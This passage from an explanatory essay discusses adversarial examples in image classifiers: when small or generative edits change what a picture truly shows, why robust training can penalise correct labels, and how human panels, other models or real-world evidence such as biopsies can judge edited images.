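| Few pixels (about 26 of 784 in successful cases) | 55% | – |
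| Up to 0.3 per pixel | 21% | 26% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel | 37% | 88% |

The results at 0.3 undermine Goodfellow's argument that this budget is too small to turn one digit into another. He compared digits within the dataset, which didn't include the altered ones.

One of the networks that Tramèr and colleagues tested had a mathematical proof guaranteeing that it would give at least 87% of test digits their original label, whatever anyone did to them within a budget of 0.4. On the 100 digits that the program had altered within that budget, the network matched the original label 96% of the time but people's labels only 63% of the time. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it relies on the original label, so the network counts as right if it still labels a digit 8 after the digit has been changed into a 3.

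In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found that attacks at the usual budget of 8 steps can change small colour photographs so much that they no longer fit their labels. This is much harder to do with a photograph than with a digit, which a few strokes can turn into another. Sharif and colleagues had shown it in such photographs only for much larger changes. Bartoldson and colleagues attacked their best network, which kept 74% accuracy, and asked people to label pictures that had fooled it. From this small study they estimated that about 10% of attacked pictures no longer fit their original label. People would therefore score only about 90% on this test, so the network's 74% is closer to human performance than it looks. The share of pictures that no longer fit their label may be lower for ordinary networks,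 because earlier research found that attacks on hardened networks mislead people more.

### Why training can make this worse

Training a network to ignore small changes rewards it for giving every picture within the budget the same label as the original. Suppose the budget is 0.3 and the nearest picture that people would label differently is 0.25 away from the original. The training then penalises the network for labelling that picture correctly. A budget of 0.2 avoids this, but the network may then change its label in response to harmless noise of 0.3. No single budget avoids both problems if some harmless changes are larger than some meaningful ones.

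Tramèr and colleagues prove that solving this with a measure of distance that never confused the two would be as hard as building a perfect classifier. Anyone who had such a measure could label a new picture correctly by copying the label of the nearest known picture.

In their tests, networks trained with larger budgets were less likely to agree with the new labels people had given to digits. When the change was at most 0.3 per pixel, an undefended network gave the new label 33% of the time, while the network hardened by Mądry and colleagues never did. These percentages come from a small number of pictures, but the pattern was the same for the other limits. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 did worse than undefended ones, so an excessive budget probably doesn't fully explain this.

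Ordinary accuracy tests miss this fault, and Tramèr and colleagues use a simplified task to show how. Each input has a true label, plus or minus, and contains a faint clue and a bold one. The faint clue always matches the label, but its value is only +0.5 or −0.5. The bold clue is +1 or −1, and it might match the label 50.5% of the time in the real world but about 95% of the time in a dataset, because datasets are tidier.

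An attacker who can change each clue by 0.99 can reverse the faint clue but not the bold one. A network that uses only the bold clue therefore still scores about 95% on the dataset under attack, even though it doesn't use the clue that determines the true label. The number of bright pixels in the handwritten digits is similar to the bold clue. It predicts 8s fairly well within the dataset but doesn't determine the true label, since an 8 drawn with thin strokes is still an 8.

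Adding small rotations and shifts to training brought networks closer to people's answers, but networks trained with large budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

### Asking people

People can relabel a picture when an edit has made the old label wrong, but as Goodfellow argued, their judgement approximates the truth without defining it. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018), which Goodfellow co-wrote, adds that if an adversarial example had to differ from human judgement, it would be impossible by definition to make one that fools people.

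The researchers showed 38 people photographs for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by flickering patterns that interrupted their view. In each session, participants chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog" or "spider" and "snake". The researchers had used ten networks to perturb some pictures by 32 steps, to make a cat register as a dog or the reverse. As a control, they added the same perturbations upside down, which left nearly all of two other networks' answers unchanged.

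People's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher when the perturbation was the right way up, according to *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), which reports the same experiment. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong labels, such as "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane that the researchers had perturbed towards "dog". They chose the targeted label more often than chance, so the perturbation did more than make the picture harder to see.

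Elsayed and colleagues conclude that they had fooled people rather than turned the cats into dogs, because anyone with enough time would generally still see the original animal. A later test of cats and dogs with no time limit mostly supports this, though people made errors on 13.5% of the perturbed pictures, compared with 8.9% of the controls. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that the perturbation may have hidden important details.

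The people who judge what an edited picture shows need enough time to look at it. If hurried judges and the classifier both label an edited picture of a cat as a dog, the researcher will record no error and miss a successful attack.

Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and reduced the perturbations to between 2 and 16 steps. In three experiments with nearly 400 people each, participants saw two versions of one photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a cat, for example. In one experiment, the photograph might show an omelette, with one version perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards a different label. At 2 steps, people chose the version the networks predicted 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A network not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. Averaged over all four perturbation sizes, people's bias towards that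 version was roughly 3 to 7 percentage points, depending on the experiment.

A picture of an omelette still shows an omelette if a perturbation makes it look slightly more like a cat. When people had to label single perturbed pictures, they made relatively few errors, even at 16 steps. This slight bias therefore gives little reason to doubt a panel's label for a clear picture. It matters more for an ambiguous one, because adding people to the panel doesn't remove a bias they share. Suppose two labels fit equally well and a perturbation gives each person a 52% chance of choosing the first. A majority of five people would choose the first label about 54% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 people would choose it about 90% of the time.

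A panel's judgement also depends on the question it is asked and the answers it can choose from. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people can reliably anticipate how a machine will label a picture designed to fool it, which is a different skill from saying what the picture shows. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that agreement between people and networks dropped almost to chance once they controlled for the choice of pictures and answers. Much of the earlier agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on features such as colour. A panel that can choose only between the original label and the classifier's answer may therefore seem to support one of them when neither fits.

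### Recent checks with people

Edits made by generative models need this kind of check more than faint noise does, because they can replace anything in the picture. Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026) ran a large check of this kind in *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*. They used generated pictures of 20 subjects, such as a particular cat or teapot, added a less prominent object to the background, and steered the image generator towards pictures that a classifier would give one of 30 chosen labels. For each of the 5,400 results, three people chose the main subject from four labels, including the real subject and the attack's target. The majority chose the real subject for 5,398 pictures.

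That is strong evidence that the main subject survived, but it doesn't always mean the classifier is wrong. In a third of the pictures, the added object belonged to the target category. If there is a zebra behind the cat, "zebra" correctly answers "What is in this picture?" even though it is a poor answer to "What is the main subject?" In one set of 1,130 successful attacks, covering the added object with white stopped 597 from working, so the classifier was often responding to something visible. Fazlija and colleagues' definition of an attack avoids this problem by requiring the original picture to have exactly one correct label.

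Their definition also requires that the label people most often give a picture stay the same after the edit. But their participants said only whether the pictures looked modified, not what they showed, so this requirement went untested. This is a problem especially for one of the six attacks, which produced entirely new pictures that only vaguely resembled the originals.

*Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) is a good model for such checks, although it tests perturbations instead of generative edits. The perturbations are meant to stop students from using AI to answer exercises that contain pictures. Three people compared 300 original and altered pictures without knowing which was which, and judged whether both contained the same content needed to answer the question. Excluding "unsure" answers, 97.8% of judgements were "same". The study also had educators assess questions with only one of the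 two versions, which is useful because seeing the original could help someone make sense of a damaged copy.

### Asking another model

Fazlija and colleagues put the cost of checking one attack at up to $4.90 with GPT-4o and about $293 with people. When they asked GPT-4o whether pictures looked modified, it correctly flagged 89% to 95% of the altered pictures for four of the six attacks, but only 61% and 29% for the other two. A model's reliability can therefore vary greatly from one kind of edit to another, though these figures don't measure how well GPT-4o would label the pictures' contents.

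Another model may also make the same mistake as the classifier. The perturbations that Elsayed and colleagues made with ten networks fooled two other networks between 57% and 89% of the time. The vision-language model that Song and colleagues used to check their edits may make mistakes of its own.

The problem is clearer in medicine. *PRISM* (2025) describes a system that edits medical images, for instance by removing a single finding, and uses a classifier to verify the change. This check can show that the edit had the intended effect on the classifier, but a radiologist might still disagree about what the image shows. Anyone who then tested the same classifier on those images would be scoring it against its own answers.

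### Checking what was photographed

For the retouched photograph of the melanoma, a biopsy is better evidence than the opinions of any number of people who look at the file. It would show that the patient has cancer even if every doctor who saw the photograph called the mole harmless. Similarly, someone who had seen the bear could say it was brown.

This works only if the picture still represents something real. A generated picture of a cat doesn't show an actual animal, and Elsayed and colleagues point out that even a perturbed photograph probably no longer matches any real scene. The crop raises another difficulty, because a dog was sitting beside the ball, but it would be unreasonable to expect a classifier to find the dog in a picture that shows only the ball.

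Who should judge the edited picture therefore depends on what the classifier's labels are meant to describe. If a clinic uses them to decide who needs treatment, they describe the patient, and labeling the retouched photograph "harmless" is a dangerous error. That label may well be right for a medical school that sorts pictures by their visible signs, because there it describes only the picture.
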